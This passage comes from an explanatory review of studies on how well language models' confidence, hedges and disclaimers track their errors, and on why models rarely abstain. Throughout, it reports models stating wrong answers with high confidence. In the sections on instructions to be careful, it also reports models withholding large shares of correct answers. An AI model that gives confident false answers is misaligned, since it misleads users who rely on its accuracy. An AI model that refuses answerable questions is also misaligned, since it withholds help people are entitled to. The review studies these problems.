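Another experiment tested whether models learn from failure. In each trial, a model was offered nine programming tasks, one at a time, and could accept or decline each. It earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, and the researchers chose tasks so that it could solve about half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about 50% by the fifth offer and began to make a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Every model continued to predict success more than half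 the time. The models' choices were broadly consistent with their own estimates, so the main problem was that the estimates were too high.

The newest models in these experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, are about a year old, and later agents may do better.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports models' accuracy and a calibration error based on their stated confidence. This measure resembles expected calibration error (ECE), but it takes the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more.

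When HLE first appeared, the leading models combined accuracy below 10% with calibration errors above 80%. Some overconfidence was built into the test, because the organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, or had answered no better than chance if they were multiple-choice. Newer models do better on both measures. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale's figures from May 2026 for these models, among others:

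| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% |

Calibration error can fall just because accuracy rises. A model whose stated confidence is always 95% has a calibration error of 87% when it gets 8% of answers right and 49% when it gets 46% right. So Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's result is compatible with confidence ratings that are almost always very high.

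GPT-5.4 Pro must have given lower ratings, averaging 82% at most, because a model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than its calibration error. A model on Scale's current leaderboard did even better, with an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20%, which limits its average confidence to about 67%. That model's accuracy is almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, so accuracy can't explain the difference in their calibration. Some improvement came earlier. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, 2025) reported much lower calibration errors for those two reasoning models than for their predecessors.

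Mistakes in the test also make models look more overconfident than they are. If the official answer is wrong, a confident correct answer counts as a confident error. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as sound, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. On the revised test, eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher. If their confidence stayed the same, the gap between average confidence and accuracy would shrink by that amount, far too little to explain most of the errors in the table.

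### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, tests whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. It does not use stated confidence. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The net score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. A model that answers 60% correctly and 30% wrongly and declines the rest scores 30.

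When the AA-Omniscience benchmark launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but the new one leaves out questions that had become too easy and gives most models lower scores, so the change of questions can't explain the rise in the top score.

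The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%. Grok 4.20 ranked first on an earlier list from Artificial Analysis, with 17%. A model could get a low rate without knowing much, by declining to answer nearly every question. The small model LFM3-1.7B is next after the Gemini models, at 8%.

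A model can have a high net score without a low hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or partially answers the other 9% or so. When it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time.

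## What unprompted hedges and disclaimers say about errors

Models give confidence ratings only when asked, and most users don't ask. The only caution these users see is what the model adds unprompted, such as a hedge ("I think" before a date) or a disclaimer (a reminder that it is not a doctor). Hedges are more common in wrong answers than in right ones, but most wrong answers don't contain any. Whether a model adds a disclaimer seems to depend mainly on the topic, the developer and the wording of the question.

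### A test with clear and incomplete questions

Sadi and colleagues studied unprompted hedging in five open models: Gemma 3, Gemma 4, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super. The models answered 142 factual questions, both in complete form and with the main subject left out. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The instructions asked for accurate, concise answers and did not mention uncertainty.

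When a question was incomplete, the models asked what the user meant or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. They answered the rest and got 52.0% of them wrong, compared with 39.1% of the complete questions they answered.

Across both forms, 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right answers contained a hedge. The other 75.3% of wrong answers were mostly plain statements. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic wording such as "definitely", so a typical error sounded like any other answer. The formula for a yes/no flag gives:

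AUROC = (1 + 0.247 − 0.111) ÷ 2 = 0.568

The reported value is 0.56 because the wording was scored on three levels instead of two. When each wrong answer is paired with each right answer, only the wrong one has a hedge in 22% of pairs, and only the right one does in 8%. The remaining 70% are ties, in which both answers have a hedge or neither does.

The percentages correspond to these numbers of answers:

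| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a hedge | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Without a hedge | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |
| All answers | 518 | 651 | 44.3% |

Checking the 200 hedged answers would turn up 128 errors, compared with about 89 in 200 answers chosen at random. Hedges are therefore a reasonable guide to which answers to check first. But the lack of a hedge is little reason to accept an answer, because 40.2% of the unhedged answers were wrong, only slightly below the 44.3% error rate for all answers.

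Hedges were no better at revealing guesses. The models had to assume a subject when they answered an incomplete question, and they could have hedged to show this. Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. They were also more common in right answers to incomplete questions, at 16.4% compared with 8.2% for complete ones. By the same formula, AUROC was about 0.57 on complete questions and 0.55 on incomplete ones. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions named the assumed subject or mentioned that something was missing.

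The test may understate what these models can do. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and the request for concise answers may have discouraged hedging. The raters also put words such as "likely" in the middle category, so some answers without a hedge still contained weak signs of doubt. Hedging also varied by model, from 39% of wrong answers for Gemma 4 to 18% for Nemotron 3 Super.

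### What changes when the instructions ask for hedges

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* extends the comparison to proprietary models from 2025. The researchers trained a small model on human ratings to score the confidence expressed in an answer's wording, and they counted a refusal as zero confidence. They then tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult, short factual questions, with and without an instruction to hedge when uncertain. The table shows the AUROC for six of the ten models.

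| Model | Plain question | Told to hedge when uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 |

With a plain question, seven of the ten models scored between 0.47 and 0.55, close to guessing. The instruction helped most of them, which suggests that they had information about their errors but did not express it by default. Some of the improvement may have come from more frequent refusals, which counted as the lowest possible confidence.

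The best way to ask also depended on the model. When Claude Sonnet 4 gave a number instead of a hedge, its AUROC on the same questions was only 0.49. GPT-5 did better with numbers, at 0.72. The choice of questions mattered too. With plain prompts, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.47 on SimpleQA but 0.68 on PopQA, another set of factual questions.

### Invented drugs

A question about something that doesn't exist should be an easy case for caution. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented drug names in *What's in a Name?*. Many drug names have standard endings that indicate their class, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. The researchers attached real endings to meaningless stems to make names such as "dimicillin", and confirmed through Google searches that no such drugs existed. They also made names with meaningless endings, such as "dimiglimto", then asked models whether each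 drug was effective and appropriate for treating a particular condition.

For three models, the researchers used another language model to check whether the answers that treated the drug as real expressed any uncertainty about it. Words such as "may" counted, as did suggesting a misspelling or saying that the answer was a guess based on the name. The table shows how many of these answers expressed uncertainty.

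| Model | Invented drug, real ending | Invented drug, meaningless ending | Real drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.8% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Meditron3-7B | 33.6% | 29.0% | 41.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 27.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

Between 66% and 98% of the answers that accepted an invented drug whose name had a real ending therefore showed no uncertainty. All three models hedged slightly more often about real drugs than about these invented ones, so a hedge did not indicate that a drug might not exist. The figures leave out answers that rejected the drug, so they don't measure how often the models made this mistake.

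The models could have hedged honestly by saying that the ending of a drug's name suggested its class, but they seldom did. In a separate multiple-choice test, three small models had to explain their answers about invented drugs. They chose the class suggested by the ending 109 times but mentioned the ending in only 22 of those explanations.

The answers could also look well informed. Mo and colleagues examined 70 answers that accepted an invented drug as real and found that 79% contained facts about existing drugs, often because the model had treated the invented name as another name for one of them.

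### Whether a hedging phrase keeps its meaning

Hedges could still be useful if each model used them consistently in its own way. If one model always wrote "perhaps" when it was about 80% sure, its users could learn to read "perhaps" as 80%. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests this idea with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. The models were prompted to hedge when uncertain, so the results may not apply to hedges that models add unprompted.

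The researchers estimated internal confidence from the agreement between repeated answers and gave each phrase a value:

value of phrase = average over sentences containing it of (1 − share of repeated answers that contradict the sentence)

For example, suppose a model writes "I think" in two sentences. If one in ten repeated answers contradicts the first sentence and five in ten contradict the second, the model's confidence is 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The value of "I think" is the average, 0.7.

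On new questions from the same set, a model's confidence in a sentence differed from the phrase's value by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. When the researchers applied the value from one set to another, the difference grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Someone who had learned how much confidence "probably" indicated in GPT-5's answers to one kind of question could therefore be badly misled on another. For several models, the same phrase tended to go with higher confidence on sets where the model was more accurate.

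Most models kept their phrases in a similar order from one set to another, but much of this came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. With the unhedged sentences removed, the correlation between the orders fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed no such fall. For most models, then, whether a sentence is hedged is more informative than whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly".

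Part of the difficulty is choosing the words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models the probabilities directly, so the models didn't have to assess their own confidence. Each prompt contained 100 probability estimates for an event such as a flood. The model chose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", to describe how likely the event was, and a separate phrase for how certain the prediction was.

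The models usually gave the same description when they saw the same numbers again. But they scored poorly on calibration, a measure that falls when a model uses a stronger phrase for a lower probability or leaves some phrases unused. They were worse at describing certainty than likelihood. Supplying summary figures instead of the 100 estimates did not solve the problem. Most of the nine models were small, but one was GPT-5.4.

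### Doubt in the reasoning trace

Some models write out their reasoning before their final reply. This text, called a trace, often contains second thoughts and corrections. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this doubt matches the model's internal confidence. A language model scored how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers compared these scores with three estimates of the reasoning model's internal confidence. The first used token probabilities, the second combined token probabilities with activations, and the third measured whether the model wrote a consistent step when it restarted from the same point.

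Decisive wording correlated only loosely with higher internal confidence. The correlation across steps was 0.45 when confidence was measured with token probabilities, 0.21 with activations and 0.16 with restarts. Decisive wording was also a poor guide to accuracy. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 had an average decisiveness of 0.68 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it got 6% of answers right, and 0.67 on a legal reasoning test, where it got 76% right.

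Researchers have not yet settled whether doubts in the trace reach the final reply. Gani and colleagues scored the steps of the trace, not the reply. The closest evidence on replies comes from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, which reports that GPT-5's hedges became more informative when it reasoned for longer. Doubts from the trace may have carried over, but longer reasoning can also change the answers, and the researchers did not match each hedge to a doubt in the trace. Kumaran found that models often give their final answer a probability close to 1 after a doubtful chain of reasoning, which suggests that some doubt gets lost.

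Developers could also use the trace directly. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) proposes an uncertainty score based on the ratio of hedging words to words that indicate checking. Models express doubt in different words, so the method builds a separate word list for each model.

### Where the cautious wording comes from

Unprompted hedges come partly from imitation. A model trained on human writing tends to hedge where people do, including where people hedge only to be polite, so its hedges don't necessarily match its own chance of being wrong.

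Gani and colleagues showed that imitation can produce this kind of caution. They compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained further on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the averages on a set of graduate-level questions.

| Model | Decisiveness, before → after | Confidence from token probabilities | Confidence using activations |
|---|---|---|---|
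| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.84 → 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.91 → 0.93 |

Both models' reasoning came to contain much more hesitation and self-questioning. Their internal confidence changed far less, and three of the four estimates of it rose. The models had learned the tone of the examples without a matching change in confidence. Because the examples came from another model and the hesitation was in the reasoning, the experiment does not prove that hedges in ordinary replies have the same origin.

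The other likely source is the ratings that developers use in later training. If raters prefer an unhedged answer to an equally accurate hedged one, training makes unhedged wording more likely everywhere, including in wrong answers. If the rating guidelines favour a disclaimer on medical questions, the model learns to add one whether or not it can answer them correctly.

This explanation is plausible, and Michael and colleagues offered a similar one for overconfident ratings, but it remains an inference because none of the experiments described here changed the ratings while keeping the rest of the training the same. Sadi and colleagues note that their results fit the idea that models are encouraged to guess when scoring gives no credit for abstaining, but they measured only behaviour, not its cause.

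### How often models add medical disclaimers

Medical disclaimers show how quickly cautious wording can change. Morton's article drew on *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* by Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), who submitted 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted explicit statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" as disclaimers, but not suggestions to see a doctor.

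For written questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes only from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2025 figure is an average across four models.

For images, the paper reports that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure does not fit its results for individual models. In 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers on images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them on 3.1% of skin images and on no other images. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, gave them on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A simple average of these rates, including the zeros, is about 10%, so the disclaimer rate probably fell by about half rather than almost to zero.

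Disclaimers can also disappear from a single product within months. GPT-4o included them in 11.7% of its answers about mammograms in May 2024, 1.7% in August and none in November. A deliberate change by OpenAI would explain this, but Sharma and colleagues could not confirm the cause because developers don't publish such details.

Better accuracy may have contributed to the decline in disclaimers. Models that interpreted images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. This does not show that one led to the other, because newer models could be more accurate and less cautious for separate reasons. The November version gave no disclaimer with any mammogram answer, right or wrong.

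How often a single model included disclaimers varied widely by topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. When interpreting images, models gave more disclaimers for those that showed a serious problem, such as a probable cancer. This is reasonable if the disclaimers are meant to send people to a doctor, but the seriousness of a condition is different from the chance that the model has misread the image.

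The user's wording also affects how often caveats appear. Sadi and colleagues found safety caveats in 90.8% of answers to their questions on risky subjects when the user gave no identity. The share rose to 99.2% when the question began with "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this", an opening the researchers also used for questions unrelated to medicine, such as those about ladders and grease fires.

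Other studies report much higher rates of disclaimers, partly because they count different things. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* reports that 99% of responses contained either a disclaimer or advice to seek care. But the rate can be high even when a study counts only explicit disclaimers. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, GPT-4o gave them in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays, far more than Sharma and colleagues found for mammograms.

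Newer models still add disclaimers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports them in 82.8% of answers to written questions about back pain, but in only 28% of answers to questions with images. ChatGPT 5 Plus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 Expert gave none on the image questions, although each model answered only five.

These counts don't show whether disclaimers appear where the answers are dangerous. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* compares, for each of ten fictional eye emergencies, how often the answers were potentially harmful with how often they contained a disclaimer. For DeepSeek R1, the two rates had almost no linear correlation, although a test with ten cases could easily miss a modest one.

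## Why doubt rarely changes the answer

A model that got every question wrong and gave each answer a 0% chance of being correct would be perfectly calibrated, but the user would still see every error. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this extreme case to argue that in many applications a model should withhold such answers instead of labelling them. Doubt can prevent an error only if it affects what the model writes, for example by leading it to decline to answer, give a vaguer answer or work out a better one.

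### Caution before and after the answer

An opening warning such as "I sometimes get dates wrong" can make the model more likely to continue with "I don't know" or a vaguer answer such as "in the late 1880s". But the warning adds no information about the date, so if the model never learned the date, any specific year it gives is still a guess.

Cautious wording in the prompt has the same limit. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

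The same paper offers a mathematical explanation for such guesses. It compares writing a response with the easier task of judging whether a given response is valid, on a test where half the responses are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a response if it assigns it a probability above 1 ÷ (number of possible errors) and otherwise rejects it. The two error rates then satisfy:

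error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid responses ÷ possible errors) − calibration gap

The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses it accepts and those responses' actual share of the training text. Both subtracted terms are small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones will therefore write many wrong birthdays.

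A model's error rate on arbitrary facts such as birthdays is roughly at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear many times. These results describe a model that has only learned to predict text. Later training can teach it to decline to answer, so hallucinations (plausible false statements) are not inevitable, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*.

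When the caution comes after the answer, the error is already in the text and can lead to others. A model that has written "1899", for example, may continue with details that fit 1899. Zhang and others studied this effect, which they called snowballing, in 2023, and Kalai and colleagues mention it among the suggested causes of hallucination.

Models that reason before replying can act on doubt more easily, because they can draft an answer, notice a problem and change it before the user sees it. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted letters reliably by spelling the word out first. These models process tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so spelling out the word made the individual letters available to count. A warning that letter counts are often wrong would not have done this.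 Reasoning helps less with an obscure birthday, which the model has to look up or decline to give.

### The RiskEval experiment

A model that can't improve a doubtful answer can still withhold it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this when the penalty for errors rises. The experiment, RiskEval, covered ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

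The prompt told the model that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost λ points and the reply "ABSTAIN" earned 0. It also asked for a confidence rating. The researchers varied λ up to 100. For a model with confidence c:

expected score of answering = c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−λ) = c × (1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if c is at least λ ÷ (1 + λ). This threshold is 0.5 when λ is 1, 0.909 when λ is 10 and 0.990 when λ is 100. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam averaged 0.888 at penalties of 10 or more. When λ is 10, answering with that confidence has an expected score of 0.888 × 11 − 10 = −0.232, so by its own rating the model would do better to abstain.

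The models almost never abstained, however high the penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed, which is reasonable because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right, but a higher penalty should have made them abstain more often. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5 nano's average confidence was 0.675 at penalties of 10 or more, so under the rule the model should have abstained on practically every question. Its decisions agreed with the rule 0.5% of the time. It abstained more on Humanity's Last Exam, where the agreement was 19%.

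A second version of the prompt told the models to abstain if they were not confident enough, but this made almost no difference.

The design may have encouraged answering. Both prompts asked for the model's "best answer", and neither stated the threshold, so the model had to derive it from the penalty. If a model wrote its answer before its confidence rating, it had also decided to answer before stating the confidence meant to guide that decision. Wang and colleagues add that a model's stated confidence may differ from its internal estimate, which could fit its decisions better.

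### Applying the threshold from outside

The researchers then decided for the models by discarding every answer with a stated confidence below λ ÷ (1 + λ), and recalculated the scores. The table gives the results on Humanity's Last Exam for six of the models, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

The researchers divided the scores by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable. On this scale, a model that answers everything scores its accuracy minus the threshold. For example, when λ is 10, a model with 40% accuracy scores 0.40 − 0.909 = −0.509.

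| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.670 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.506 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.761 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.935 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule raised the scores of all ten models on this test, but their confidence was too inflated for any of them to reach zero, the score for abstaining on every question. Qwen3-Next had an expected calibration error of 0.816, so its wrong answers often passed even a high threshold. GPT-5 nano came closest to zero because its confidence ratings were low enough for the rule to discard nearly all of its answers.

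The threshold rule can correct poor decisions only as well as the confidence ratings allow, so it worked better on GPQA Diamond, where stated confidence was closer to accuracy. At the same high penalties, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from −0.063 to 0.007 and GPT-5 mini's from −0.181 to 0.007. On the easy GSM8K questions, it lowered GPT-5 nano's score from 0.005 to 0.002. That model's stated confidence averaged only 81% although nearly all its answers were right, so the rule discarded correct answers.

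Reasoning improved the answers and the ratings more than the decisions. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2's expected calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 0.741 to 0.474, but its decisions agreed with the rule only 12% of the time, down from 18%.

### Why models learn to guess

One possible reason that doubt rarely changes a model's answer is the way models are usually scored. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, which is higher than the 0 for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They compare models to students who guess in exams because a blank scores nothing.

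Nine of the ten influential benchmarks examined in one study gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its guidelines may rate such a reply below an answer with factual errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a similar argument about four older benchmarks and notes that the incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where even a random guess has a positive expected score.

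Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. They ran the test once with only the questions and once with an added instruction to always guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
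| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On plain questions, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5 mini despite making almost four times as many errors. A developer who chose between them on accuracy alone would pick o4-mini, the model that guesses. When both had to guess, GPT-5 mini scored higher.

The instruction raised GPT-5 mini's share of right answers by 5.8 points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points. Assuming its other answers stayed much the same, about nine in ten of the answers it had been withholding were wrong.

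Scoring is probably not the only cause of guessing. Training on human ratings can also favour confident answers, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Kalai and colleagues show that guessing improves scores under common scoring rules, and that developers use those scores to choose data, methods and models. They do not measure how much of any model's guessing results from scoring.

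They propose stating the penalty for an error in each test question, which they call an open rubric. A penalty of L has the same effect as giving 0 points for an error and L ÷ (1 + L) points for abstaining. For example, a penalty of 3 is equivalent to 75% credit for "I don't know". In both cases, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

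### Whether stated stakes change the decision

Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They set the reward for abstaining at 0, 50%, 75% and 90%, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the reward rose.

At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 improved by less. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero even when the rule was stated. They adjusted to the stakes, but they would have scored higher by declining every question.

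These models responded more than those in RiskEval, perhaps partly because of the wording. A reward of 75% gives the threshold directly, whereas the model has to convert a penalty of 3 into a threshold. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that GPT-5 mini's decisions were far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. But Kalai and colleagues saw similar performance in a small check with penalties, so wording may not be the whole explanation. RiskEval also used different questions and several smaller models.

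There is good evidence that a model's confidence influences whether it abstains. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form. They first measured confidence from token probabilities when the models had to answer, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. For GPT-4o, a 10-percentage-point increase in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

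The researchers also steered Gemma 3's activations, as in the earlier experiments on its ratings. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. Confidence therefore helps cause the decision to answer or abstain, which fits Kumaran's evidence that stated confidence predicts whether a model will commit to an answer.

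In the last stage, the prompt told the model to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it did not follow the instruction exactly. The fitted relationship for the point at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was approximately:

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6 (both in percent)

When GPT-4o was 80% confident, that point was a threshold of about 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have kept answering until the threshold reached 80%, so GPT-4o abstained too readily. It also shifted gradually from answering to abstaining, instead of switching at a clear cut-off.

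Given the same prompt, Gemma 3 abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that worked best. They also left out Llama 3.1 70B because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in the earlier stage. These results show what some models can do with a suitable prompt, so they don't contradict RiskEval, which used the same prompts for every model.

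The two sets of results are also compatible because a model can withhold its least confident answers first and still keep roughly the same cut-off when the penalty for errors rises. Kumaran and colleagues gave models the cut-off, while RiskEval gave them only the penalties from which to calculate one. Models may be able to rank their answers by confidence but unable to use a penalty to decide whether to answer.

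How often a model abstains also depends on the questions. In Kalai and colleagues' test, GPT-5 mini gave no answer to 63% of plain SimpleQA questions. In Zong and colleagues' study, it answered 97% of plain PopQA questions, and more than half of its answers were wrong.

The newest evidence suggests that these habits persist. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports tests of eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, the models abstained on 0% to 63% of questions. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one should have made abstaining the only good choice, but it raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average. Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra responded most, with increases of about 11 points. The increases for the other six were small enough that they could be due to chance. *AgentAbstain*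 (2026) similarly reports that agents abstained no more reliably when an action would change something than when they only had to find information.

### Instructions to be careful

An instruction to be careful can reduce errors by making the model answer less often. To judge the instruction, researchers also need to know how many correct answers it prevents.

Kumaran and colleagues told models to "be very careful" and to abstain if no option was clearly correct. When GPT-4o could not abstain, it answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. When it could, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 56.6%. Wrong answers fell by almost two thirds, but accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%.

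Assuming GPT-4o's choices otherwise stayed the same, it withheld about 63% of the answers it would have gotten wrong and 53% of those it would have gotten right. Treated as a yes/no flag for errors, withholding has an AUROC of 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from withholding answers at random. The prompt may have contributed by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

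Zong and colleagues tested more elaborate instructions. In one prompt, they told models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. In the full I-CALM prompt, they asked for a confidence rating and offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 70% confidence. They also listed five principles, including telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

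Whenever a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess to see which withheld answers were right. The table shows the results on PopQA.

| Model and instruction | Questions answered | Wrong among answers given | Errors withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain | 97% | 53% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 88% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini, full prompt | 56% | 36% | 64% | 19% |
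| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plain | 100% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, "I don't know" | 70% | 33% | 47% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, full prompt | 71% | 32% | 50% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B, plain | 96% | 68% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, "I don't know" | 0.2% | 12% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B, full prompt | 45% | 52% | 69% | 20% |

The simple instruction worked reasonably well for Gemini but made Llama refuse almost everything. All three models abstained more selectively with the full prompt. For GPT-5 mini, abstention flagged errors with an AUROC of 0.72 under the full prompt, compared with 0.67 under the simple instruction. Adding the principles to the payoffs and confidence request gave the best-targeted abstention in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set.

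Each part of the prompt contributed. Without the confidence request, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of the questions and withheld many more right answers. It answered 76% without the payoffs and 68% without the principles, and in both cases more of its answers were wrong. For Gemini and Llama, the principles helped most. So general advice about honesty and evidence can help, at least when the prompt also includes an explicit option to decline and a stated reward for declining.

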